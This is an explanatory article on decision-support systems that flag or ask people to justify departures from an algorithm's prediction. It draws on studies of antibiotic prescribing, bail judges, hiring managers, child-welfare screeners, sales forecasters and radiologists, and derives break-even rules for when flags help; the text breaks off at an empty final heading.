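# Asking People to Justify Departures from an Algorithm's Prediction

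## What these prompts are and which mistakes they are meant to prevent

Many workplaces now use a predictive model alongside a person who usually makes the final decision. When the two disagree, some of these systems show a warning that the decision looks like a mistake, prompt the person for a reason, or do both. Designers add these prompts to catch human errors that the model can detect. But the model also makes errors, and a person who disagrees with it may know something it does not take into account.

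A hospital doctor treating an adult for an abdominal infection may order an extended-spectrum antibiotic, which also works against resistant bacteria, to be safe. Most such patients do not need it, and heavy use breeds further resistance. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) attributes much of the overuse to clinical uncertainty. When the doctor enters the order, a model built on the records of 225,000 earlier patients estimates this patient's risk of carrying a multidrug-resistant organism. If the risk is below 10%, a window shows the estimate and recommends a standard drug. The doctor can keep the original order but, according to Healio's *Computer prompt cuts extended-spectrum antibiotic use for abdominal infections by 35%* (2024), has to give a reason. Researchers have tested this design in large hospital trials.

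The doctor's order is a *departure*, a human choice that differs from what the model predicts is right, whether or not the person has seen the prediction. If the doctor reads the recommendation and keeps the order, the departure becomes an *override*. If the doctor switches to the standard drug, the result is *adherence*, a final decision that matches the recommendation. The window is both an *error flag*, a message that the model predicts the person's decision is wrong, and a *reason request*, a step in which the person is asked or required to explain the departure. *Prompt* means either one, or the two together.

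Flags differ in how specific they are. Knowledge at Wharton distinguishes an attention signal, which only alerts a doctor that something is wrong and needs attention, from an action signal, which specifies the diagnosis and treatment. The antibiotic window is an action signal. When there are only two options, the distinction nearly disappears, because flagging one option suggests the other.

### Before or after the decision

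The doctor sees the antibiotic prompt only after choosing a drug, and only if the patient is at low risk, Gohil told CIDRAP in *Computerized stewardship prompt linked to improved antibiotic prescribing in 2 trials*. Other systems show the recommendation with the case, before the person has decided anything. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this arrangement concurrent, and call it sequential when the person decides first. They point out that in many real workplaces no one makes an independent decision before seeing the model's prediction, and that people who decide first may anchor on their first guess.

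The order of events also determines what an analyst can learn later. In a decide-first design, the log records the person's original choice, so an analyst can count the departures that people withdrew after a flag. When the prediction comes first, every departure is already an override, and the analyst can't tell what the person would have chosen alone.

Decide-first flags appear only when the person and the model disagree, though, so they miss mistakes that both make. Suppose a doctor orders the standard drug for a patient who does have a resistant infection, and the model also puts the risk under 10%. No window opens, and the mistaken order goes through. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise counts reliance only where the person's first decision differs from the advice, because a person who already agreed with the model and keeps their decision gives no evidence of relying on it.

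### Four outcomes

Schoeffer and colleagues sort decisions between two options by whether the recommendation was right and whether the person followed it. A "right override" means overriding a wrong recommendation. The percentages come from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with a model's advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

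| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person adheres** | Right adherence: correct decision (54.2%) | Wrong adherence: mistake (15.3%) |
| **Person overrides** | Wrong override: mistake (20.8%) | Right override: correct decision (9.7%) |

Participants ended up correct in 63.9% of cases (54.2 plus 9.7), while the model alone would have been correct in 75%. The 11.1-point shortfall equals the wrong overrides minus the right ones. In any such table, a person who can override the model improves on it only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

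Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the recommendation alone and 66.9% with all the additional information. Participants who saw everything accepted correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, against 67.8%) but caught fewer of the model's errors (35.4%, against 43.8%). Their accuracy rose because they agreed with the model more and the model was usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy in this way, solely by making people follow recommendations more often.

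The same ambiguity applies to every prompt. A prompt has a *selective effect* if it reduces wrong departures more than right ones, and it causes *uniform deterrence* if it reduces all departures alike because departing has become more burdensome. The total number of departures, and even total accuracy, can move in the same direction in both cases.

### Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and overreliance

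The wrong-adherence cell contains cases of *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. The wrong-override cell contains the opposite mistake, which researchers call under-reliance. The best-known explanation for under-reliance is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a model's predictions even though they are more accurate than one's own.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus over ten further rounds. People who had watched the model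 perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake.

Aversion in this sense is a policy rather than a single error, because participants rejected the model for all ten rounds at once. Someone who always ignores a model will sometimes be right, in cases where the model fails, so an averse person's decisions fall in both cells of the override row.

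Later experiments seemed to point the other way. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought other people had. Researchers whom the team asked to predict the result of a similar experiment expected the reverse.

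The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the control conditions of the 2015 studies, who had not seen the model err, chose the model more often than the human. In their own experiments, appreciation was weaker when people weighed an algorithm against their own estimate instead of somebody else's. It was also weaker among experienced professionals, who relied on the advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. People who get these prompts at work are often experts, are defending their own judgment and have seen the model fail. Aversion is most likely under those conditions. But presuming it would be rash, because the same workplace can contain people who follow the model when it is wrong, and a prompt to justify departures doesn't help them.

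Whether algorithm aversion is a mistake depends on whether the algorithm predicts better than people do. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, find the term used when the model is known to be better, when nobody knows which is better, and when people are better. Preferring the human looks like a plain error only in the first situation, and even then, they add, there might be a good reason to favour the human in a particular case. One cause of aversion they list is the belief that experts have knowledge that algorithms lack, a belief that is sometimes true.

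### The broken leg

The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared expert judgment with statistical formulas. Grove and Meehl retold it in 1996. A sociologist uses an equation to predict who will go to the cinema, and it gives a probability of 0.84 that Professor X will go on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X has broken a femur and is immobile in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 0.84. The cast is an example of *private information*, which is anything with predictive value that the person can use but that is not in the model. Each such fact may be too rare to build into a formula, but there are many of them, and together they can cover a sizable group of cases.

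Meehl meant the example as a warning as much as a concession. It works because it is almost certain both that the leg is broken and that a person in a hip cast stays at home. When a parole board or an admissions committee sets a formula aside because of some special circumstance, it can seldom be that sure of either the circumstance or its effect. Grove and Meehl add an arithmetic argument. An expert's predictions either agree with the formula or contradict it. Where they agree, the hit rates are identical, so experts who were right more often than not when they contradicted the formula would beat it overall. Comparative studies showed that they did not, so their departures tended to be wrong. According to Grove and Meehl, experts miss this because they remember the cases in which they could have corrected the formula's errors and forget the errors they would have added.

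That argument concerns departures as a group, but departures differ in kind. Many, perhaps most, involve no special fact. The expert gives the wrong weight to facts the formula already uses, or weighs them differently from day to day. Grove and Meehl allow that true broken-leg departures might improve accuracy while the inconsistent ones outweigh them in the totals. In that case, talking experts out of broken-leg departures would reduce accuracy, because it would remove the good departures and leave the inconsistent ones. They wanted experts to keep the right to depart but to set a high threshold for using it, and they knew of no study that had addressed the question.

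A hospital's log doesn't show whether a doctor placed an order out of habit or because they had spotted something. Asking for a reason is an attempt to find out.

### How a prompt can change a decision

The hope is that a prompt makes the person think again. The doctor ordered the broad drug by habit, sees the flag, looks at the chart and changes the order. The better people are at recognising their own slips on a second look, the more the prompt would correct mistaken departures while leaving sound ones in place. But the prompt may also bias the second look. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports that people who worked with a model in the role of devil's advocate accepted fewer of its errors but also rejected more of its good advice. Making people doubt the model moved them away from it whether it was right or wrong, and a flag that makes people doubt themselves could just as well move them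 towards it whether it is right or wrong.

A prompt can also give information to the user or collect it from them. The antibiotic window shows the doctor a patient-specific risk that the doctor probably could not have worked out unaided, which can change the order immediately. The reason the doctor types may record a fact missing from the model's data. That fact may help improve the model for later patients, but it changes this patient's treatment only if a colleague reads it in time or the system can revise its estimate.

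Asking for a reason can also deter departures, even if nobody reconsiders the decision, because typing a reason takes effort and the record exposes the doctor to scrutiny. The abstract *INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial* reports that prescribers in the pneumonia version of the antibiotic programme received feedback on how they had responded to prompts. A small burden should put off people who care little about the departure but not those who feel sure, which is roughly the high threshold that Grove and Meehl wanted. But this sorts good departures from bad only if people who feel sure are more likely to be right, and a busy doctor with a good reason may still find it quicker to follow the algorithm.

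Finally, a prompt can change what people choose before it appears. A doctor who has seen the prompt a dozen times may order the standard drug from the start. Then no prompt appears and no departure is logged, so a count of how people respond to prompts leaves out this effect. The antibiotic trials avoided this problem by measuring the days of extended-spectrum treatment across whole hospitals, regardless of how each decision was made. That total includes all four effects but can't separate them.

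### Friction and accuracy

It is tempting to treat friction as the opposite of accuracy, as if a prompt that works by nuisance could not improve decisions. It can. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) contains a simple model of advice-taking that fits the decide-first case. Let *p* be the person's accuracy and *m* the model's, and suppose that their errors are independent and that nobody changes a decision with which the model agrees. Let *h* be the share of justified flags that people heed and *f* the share of mistaken flags that they heed. Then

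$$\text{final accuracy} = pm + p(1-m)(1-f) + (1-p)\,m\,h$$

The three terms cover cases where the person and the model are both right, where the person is right and resists a mistaken flag, and where the person is wrong and heeds a justified one. A selective prompt raises *h* more than *f*. Uniform deterrence raises both by the same amount, which increases accuracy whenever the model is more accurate than the unaided person (*m* > *p*). This is a restatement of Grove and Meehl's arithmetic.

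Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. In every hundred decisions, 38 are flagged because the person disagrees with the model. The person is wrong in 24 of these and right in 14. If people switch to the model's answer on a random half of the flagged decisions, accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If they switch on all of them, it reaches 80%, the model's own score, and pressure alone cannot raise it further. A prompt that led people to switch on half the decisions where they were wrong, and on none where they were right, would raise it to 82%.

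Accuracy weights all errors equally, but in real decisions they are rarely equally serious. The five-point gain from random compliance is the net result of correcting twelve mistakes and making seven right decisions wrong. If those seven decisions involve patients with resistant infections who now get the weaker drug, the harm to them may outweigh the benefit of the twelve corrections.

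## Finding out whether people know things the model does not

If people have no useful information that the model lacks, a prompt can at best get them to follow the model, which was 80% accurate in the invented example above. If they do have such information, a prompt that works by pressure will keep them from using some of it. A designer needs at least a rough idea of which case applies before deciding how much pressure a prompt should apply.

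Extra information is not always useful. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts. They separate the recorded facts that an algorithm uses from two other influences on a judge: case-specific facts that nobody entered in the data, such as a gang tattoo, and noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Only outcomes can distinguish a departure prompted by the tattoo from one prompted by tiredness. The review found little evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions.

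The most careful test comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores that risk by adding up points for age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends release or detention. The judges see the recommendation before deciding and can override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

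### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override the algorithm because she ranks defendants differently, or because she agrees with its ranking but wants to release more or fewer people. Only a different ranking can reflect private information, since a preference for more or fewer releases is a view about how much risk to accept.

Angelova and colleagues separate the two by moving the algorithm's cutoff until it releases the same share of defendants as the judge. For judge *j* they calculate

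$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom the judge released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate that would result from releasing the same number of people in order of their risk scores, lowest first. A positive difference means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

Suppose three judges each see 1,000 comparable defendants and each release 800. The algorithm's official cutoff would release 900, with a misconduct rate of 15%. A stricter cutoff would release only the 800 defendants with the lowest scores, with a misconduct rate of 14%.

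| | Misconduct among the 800 released | Algorithm at 800 releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 128 (16%) | 112 (14%) | +2 points |
| **Judge B** | 112 (14%) | 112 (14%) | 0 |
| **Judge C** | 96 (12%) | 112 (14%) | −2 points |

Judge B follows the algorithm's ranking exactly but stops at 800. This takes 100 overrides, none of which draws on any information about who is dangerous. Anyone could match Judge B's apparent one-point improvement on the algorithm at its official cutoff by tightening that cutoff. Judge A would do better to follow the ranking. Judge C either knows something the algorithm does not or weighs the recorded facts better than it does.

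### Outcomes that nobody sees

No court could look up the 14% in the table. Suppose Judge A released 700 of the 800 lowest-scoring defendants and jailed the other 100. Those 100 could not miss a court date, so nobody knows whether they would have. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. If the judge jailed the riskier defendants, calculating the algorithm's record from the 700 alone would make it look better than it is. Assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail avoids that error, but the resulting range is too wide to show how many judges did worse than the algorithm. In the real data, it runs from 0% to 98% of judges.

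Judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge heard a case was close to random. Each judge's caseload therefore had about the same underlying risk, and the outcomes of defendants one judge released can help estimate what defendants detained by another judge would have done if released.

1. Take all the defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff. Their average risk is the same for every judge, apart from chance.
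2. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Plot the judges as points, fit a line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released the whole group would leave no outcomes missing, so the height of the line at that point estimates the group's average risk.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of release rates.
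5. Subtract the algorithm's rate from each judge's own at the matching release rate.

In the invented court, a judge who released 80% of the low-scoring group might see 12% misconduct, and a judge who released 90% might see 13%. The line through those points reaches 14% at full release, which is the figure in the table. In the real court, the line reached 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

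The result depends on extending that line correctly. The extension is short, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues also tried stopping the line at the most lenient judge and assuming the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges then did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

### What the judges' discretion added

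On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than a lottery releasing the same number of people. The 70% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so it supports only the rough claim that most judges did no better than a lottery. A lottery would produce a misconduct rate equal to the average risk of all defendants, 14.7%, while the rate among those the judges released was 15.9%.

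The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and probably not by luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be pursuing a different goal, since the results hardly changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

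Grove and Meehl would have predicted this for departures as a group, but some people in the bail data made departures that were worth keeping.

### What separated the better judges

Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if they estimated at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. They classed all the others as high-skill, including judges whose records were unclear. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

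The high-skill and low-skill judges gave similar weight to the recorded facts and overrode the algorithm equally often and at the same risk scores, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. The researchers then built a model of each group that predicted, from the recorded facts alone, whom those judges would release. The two models' predicted decisions performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The real high-skill judges did better than their model, while the real low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used facts the algorithm did not have.

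Most of those facts were readily available. Judges generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the report contained details that the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither detail predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose report included an aggravating factor noted by a court officer, although both details predicted misconduct.

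The low-skill judges also reacted to events that had no bearing on the case before them. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no such drop. Across all judges, the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct among the people released.

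Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges, who rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to require money bail. High-skill and low-skill judges gave about equal weight to the recorded facts. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to give high weight to factors such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and 19 points less likely to give high weight to demographic factors, chiefly race. With so few respondents, these differences are only just distinguishable from chance. They fit the judges' decisions in court, where low-skill judges relied more on money bail and high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

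Another possible explanation for that pattern is that supervision or treatment itself prevents misconduct, so some of the high-skill judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions.

Background would do little to help a designer pick out the good judges. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

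### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Few organisations assign cases at random. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used a cruder check that needs only ordinary personnel records. It covered 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, where an online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could overrule the test, and they made an exception when they hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. More exceptions should lead to better workers if managers make them only on good private information, and to worse workers if they make them out of bias or mistaken beliefs.

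Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires who stayed 6–7% less time. Length of stay mattered a great deal to these firms because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

This comparison has gaps. Some managers may have faced unusually weak green applicants, or hired a yellow only after the greens turned the job down, and the data did not include job offers. Selective labels are a problem here too, since an applicant who is never hired has no length of stay. But some applicants passed over one month were hired in a later one, and Hoffman and colleagues compared them with the lower-rated people whom managers had hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired first, and passed-over yellows about 12%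 longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, which could be due to chance. For the workers whose hourly output the firms recorded, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

In these firms, the managers who overruled most did worst, but in the bail court, how often judges overrode had no detectable relationship with the quality of their overrides. A high override rate is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone's decisions, but not a substitute for checking their outcomes. The hiring result may apply only to simple, standardised work. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions could be worth more when the job is complex. The managers they studied also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

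### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

People seem more useful when the model malfunctions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, computed from administrative records. A technical fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some families received the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

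Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% of the rest. They were responding to risk that the display did not show. They were worse at correcting overestimates, and the correction was clear only among the highest scores.

The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all calls with this label and 43% of the calls that had received it by mistake, so they departed from the label more often when it was wrong. The approval step did not stop them from telling correct labels from mistaken ones, but the data can't show whether it helped, because the county never ran the tool without it.

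These workers had heard the call, and they could open the same administrative records, which still held the correct values. Much of what they knew and the model didn't was information its designers had intended it to have. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a faulty input, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a model that works. It mainly measures their decisions against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the child. The investigations provide some independent evidence. When staff investigated calls in the 11-to-15 band, the agency opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated ones and for 15% of the others.

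The hotline workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. If not, testing for private information in a tool's first year may overstate how much people will contribute later.

### College advisers and matched students

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked at whether five advisers at Georgia State University knew things about students that an algorithm did not. The advisers could see the algorithm's assessment of which students were at risk, and they logged what they did at each meeting by choosing from a list of 20 interventions, such as recommending a schedule. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings, far fewer cases than in the bail study.

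Their test pairs students who look nearly identical in the administrative data. If the advisers know nothing beyond those data and their actions have no effect, it should make no difference which student in a pair received the intervention. The researchers repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions within randomly chosen pairs and measured how closely the actions matched the students' later results each time. An intervention passed if the real actions matched those results better than almost all the shuffled versions. Because some help goes to students in trouble, the researchers also looked for interventions that predicted bad results.

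Five of the 20 interventions passed, and they made up 67% of everything the advisers did. Schechtman and colleagues call these interventions only "potentially" expert, because an action can predict a result by causing it, or for a trivial reason. For example, students who plan to come back next term are the ones who ask for help with a schedule. The researchers prove that data of this kind can't by themselves establish that an adviser used private information well. They then read the advisers' notes, which mentioned things like personal circumstances, career goals and money troubles.

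Two further problems make the 67% a weaker guide to departures from a prediction. First, none of the advisers' actions was an override, because they were choosing how to help a student, not contradicting a recommendation. Second, the students were matched on facts recorded when they enrolled, so anything that happened later, such as a poor grade last term, would count as outside information, although an up-to-date model could easily include it.

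### Sales forecasters who adjust the numbers

Companies that forecast demand for their products let staff adjust a statistical forecast by hand. Selective labels are hardly a problem here, because the company learns its sales whether or not anyone adjusted the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. At three of them, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

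The average gain was small, but the effect varied widely between kinds of adjustment. Big changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. If these forecasters had made only their downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the failures to optimism. They suggest that large changes did well because a forecaster who makes one risks embarrassment in front of senior managers, and so wants a good reason first. If they are right, the fear of embarrassment was already having the effect that designers want from a request for reasons.

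At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, rather than likely sales, so that the shops would not run out. Scoring their departures against actual sales would have counted a sensible precaution as a mistake.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled a much larger set of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. The results were less encouraging, with adjustments improving accuracy and reducing bias for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments again did better than upward ones. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Applying a statistical correction for bias to the adjusted forecasts made them more accurate,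 and this requires no prompt and takes none of the forecaster's time.

### What a designer can do with few data

Most organisations won't have 62 judges or a rota that assigns cases at random. As the retailer's case shows, they can still begin by asking what people are trying to achieve when they depart from the prediction. A hospital doctor who orders the broader antibiotic may accept the model's estimate of 8% but think 8% is too high a risk to take. Like Judge B, the doctor would then disagree about the cutoff rather than the patient, and seeing the estimate again wouldn't resolve that.

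If outcomes are visible for every case, the next step is to count right and wrong overrides, separately for each direction of override and type of case. If some outcomes are missing, matching can help, as long as both cases in each pair have a known outcome. For example, a model predicts which deliveries will arrive on time, and a planner overrides some of the "on time" predictions. An analyst pairs each of 100 overridden deliveries with one that has the same model inputs but whose prediction the planner left alone. In 40 pairs, exactly one of the two deliveries arrives late. If the planner knows nothing extra, the overridden delivery should be the late one in about 20 of those pairs. Chance alone would make it the late one in 28 or more pairs less than once in a hundred times.

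That result would show that the planner has private information, but not that the overrides improve accuracy. If both deliveries were late in another two pairs, 30 of the 100 overridden deliveries arrived late, compared with 14 of their matches. The planner can tell which deliveries are riskier, but is wrong 70% of the time when predicting that one will be late. Returning all 100 decisions to the model would improve accuracy. Finding out what the planner had noticed and adding it to the model might improve accuracy further.

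Ranking individuals takes far more data than detecting that a group knows things the model does not. The judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases each, and each released roughly 500 people. A misconduct rate measured on 500 people can easily be three percentage points too high or too low by chance, and the average gap between judge and algorithm was only 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to say reliably which ones. A designer with 50 overrides per person has too little data to pick out the best performers and exempt them from justifying their overrides.

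Averaging everyone's results together can hide opposite effects. In the bail court, making every judge follow the algorithm would have reduced misconduct overall, but it would also have lost the gains from judges who did better than the algorithm. In the forecasting companies, results differed between upward and downward changes, and on the child-welfare hotline they differed between scores that were too low and scores that were too high. Comparing types of case is often easier than comparing people, because each estimate can use everyone's decisions.

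The answer can also change when the model changes. Angelova and colleagues repeated their comparison with a more sophisticated algorithm that used the same inputs, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. They also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the best judges use. Each improvement would leave people with less to add, so a prompt designed to leave room for their knowledge under the old model may leave too much under the new one.

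## Choosing which decisions to flag

Whether to show a flag depends on how often people are wrong in the cases it covers, how they react to it and how much of their time it takes.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a person has made a yes-or-no decision and a model predicts that the opposite is right. Four quantities determine whether a flag is worth showing:

- *q* is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong.
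- *a* is the chance that a person reverses a wrong decision when flagged.
- *b* is the chance that a person reverses a right decision when flagged.
- *c* is the cost of one prompt in units of one error, so *c* = 0.05 means that twenty prompts cost as much as one error.

(The earlier accuracy formula called *a* and *b* by the letters *h* and *f*.) On average, each flag repairs *qa* decisions and spoils (1 − *q*)*b*. It pays when

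$$qa - (1-q)b - c > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{b+c}{a+b}$$

If people reverse 40% of their wrong decisions and 10% of their right ones when flagged, and prompts have no other downside, the break-even *q* is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. At those rates, 100 flags repair 24 decisions and spoil 4 if 60% of the flagged decisions are wrong, but repair 6 and spoil 8.5 if only 15% are wrong. In the second case, the flags do more harm than good even though people are four times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, because so many more of the flagged decisions are right.

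When the prompt deters uniformly, *a* equals *b*, and the break-even point is 50% before costs, however strong the pressure. The more selective the prompt, the further below 50% a designer can set the cutoff for flagging.

A designer can estimate *c* by dividing the time a prompt takes by the amount of staff time that preventing one error is worth. If a prompt takes 30 seconds and preventing an error is worth ten minutes, *c* is 0.05 and the break-even point rises from 20% to 30%. Once *c* reaches *a*, no flag is worth showing, even if every flagged decision is wrong. *c* should also include any attention that the prompt takes away from later prompts, which is harder to measure.

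The two kinds of error may also differ in seriousness. Let *k* be the harm from spoiling a right decision, relative to the harm from the error that the flag is meant to repair. The rule becomes

$$q > \frac{kb+c}{a+kb}$$

A hospital might consider it ten times as bad to give too weak a drug to a patient with a resistant infection as to give an unnecessarily broad one to another patient. With the same *a* and *b*, and ignoring the time a flag takes, a flag against the broad drug is then worthwhile only if *q* is above 71%. For a flag warning that the standard drug may be too weak, *q* only has to be above 2.4%. A single confidence cutoff would be badly wrong for at least one of these flags. The antibiotic trials applied their 10% threshold only to flags against the broad drug.

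### Why the model's accuracy does not give q

It is tempting to assume that a model that is right 94% of the time will be right in about 94% of the cases it flags. But flags appear only where the person and the model disagree, and much of the model's accuracy comes from easy cases on which they agree. As in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the disagreements. If *m* and *p* are again the accuracy of the model and the person, and they disagree in a share *d* of all yes-or-no decisions, then

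$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m-p}{2d}$$

If the two are equally accurate, *q* is 50%, whether both are right 60% of the time or 99%.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* gives the figures needed to calculate *q* for a real example. An AI system working alone read 1,075 of 1,143 cases correctly, or 94.1%. Radiologists who could consult it read 1,067 correctly, or 93.4%, and their readings differed from the AI's in 144 cases. The AI was therefore right in 76 of those 144, so *q* is 53%.

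Private information lowers *q* because people who have it tend to disagree with the model when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and people follow it unless they know something extra or make a slip. They catch 60 of its 100 errors and make 40 slips, so *q*, the share of their departures that are mistakes, is 40%. If more careful colleagues with the same knowledge made only 10 slips, *q* would fall to 14%. Flagging the careful group's departures would do more harm than good in the worked example, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups.

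The same model can therefore be worth heeding for some users and not for others. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* counted disagreements between one AI system and readers of different experience in Singapore. Its counts also allow a separate *q* for each direction of disagreement:

| | AI right, all disagreements | AI right when it saw cancer and the reader did not | AI right when the reader saw cancer and it did not |
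|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultants** | 55% | 67% | 20% |
| **Senior residents** | 63% | 72% | 28% |
| **Junior residents** | 67% | 73% | 37% |

The radiologist's experience matters here, but the direction of the disagreement matters more. With the *a* and *b* of the worked example, challenging a consultant who has read a scan as cancer when the AI has not would do about as much good as harm if both errors were equally serious. But missing a cancer is more serious than a false alarm, and reversing the consultant's correct reading would mean missing one. A designer could reasonably flag only the readings in which the AI detects something that the radiologist does not.

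In some settings *q* is so low that hardly any flags would be justified. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones fragile. A majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found at least one discrepancy between the AI and the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, and a specialist who reviewed them sided with the report in all but two. The specialist may have been wrong in some cases, and many of the discrepancies concerned a nodule's size or location rather than a yes-or-no finding. Even so, flagging all 546 would have wasted a lot of time.

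Whether overrides help can depend as much on the type of case as on the type of user. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer. Merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. The overrides raised profits on products with growing sales, for which the tool had little history, and lowered them on products in decline. Flagging only overrides on declining products would leave the better overrides alone.

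An average *q* above the break-even point can hide a group of flags that does more harm than good. Suppose a system flags 100 decisions that are wrong 60% of the time and another 100 that are wrong 15% of the time. The average is 37.5%, above the 20% break-even point, and the system repairs 30 decisions and spoils 12.5, a net gain of 17.5. Without the second hundred flags, it would repair 24 and spoil 4, a net gain of 20 with half the interruptions. So the rule should apply to each group of flags separately, provided each group has enough known outcomes to estimate *q*.

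### Predicting when advice will help

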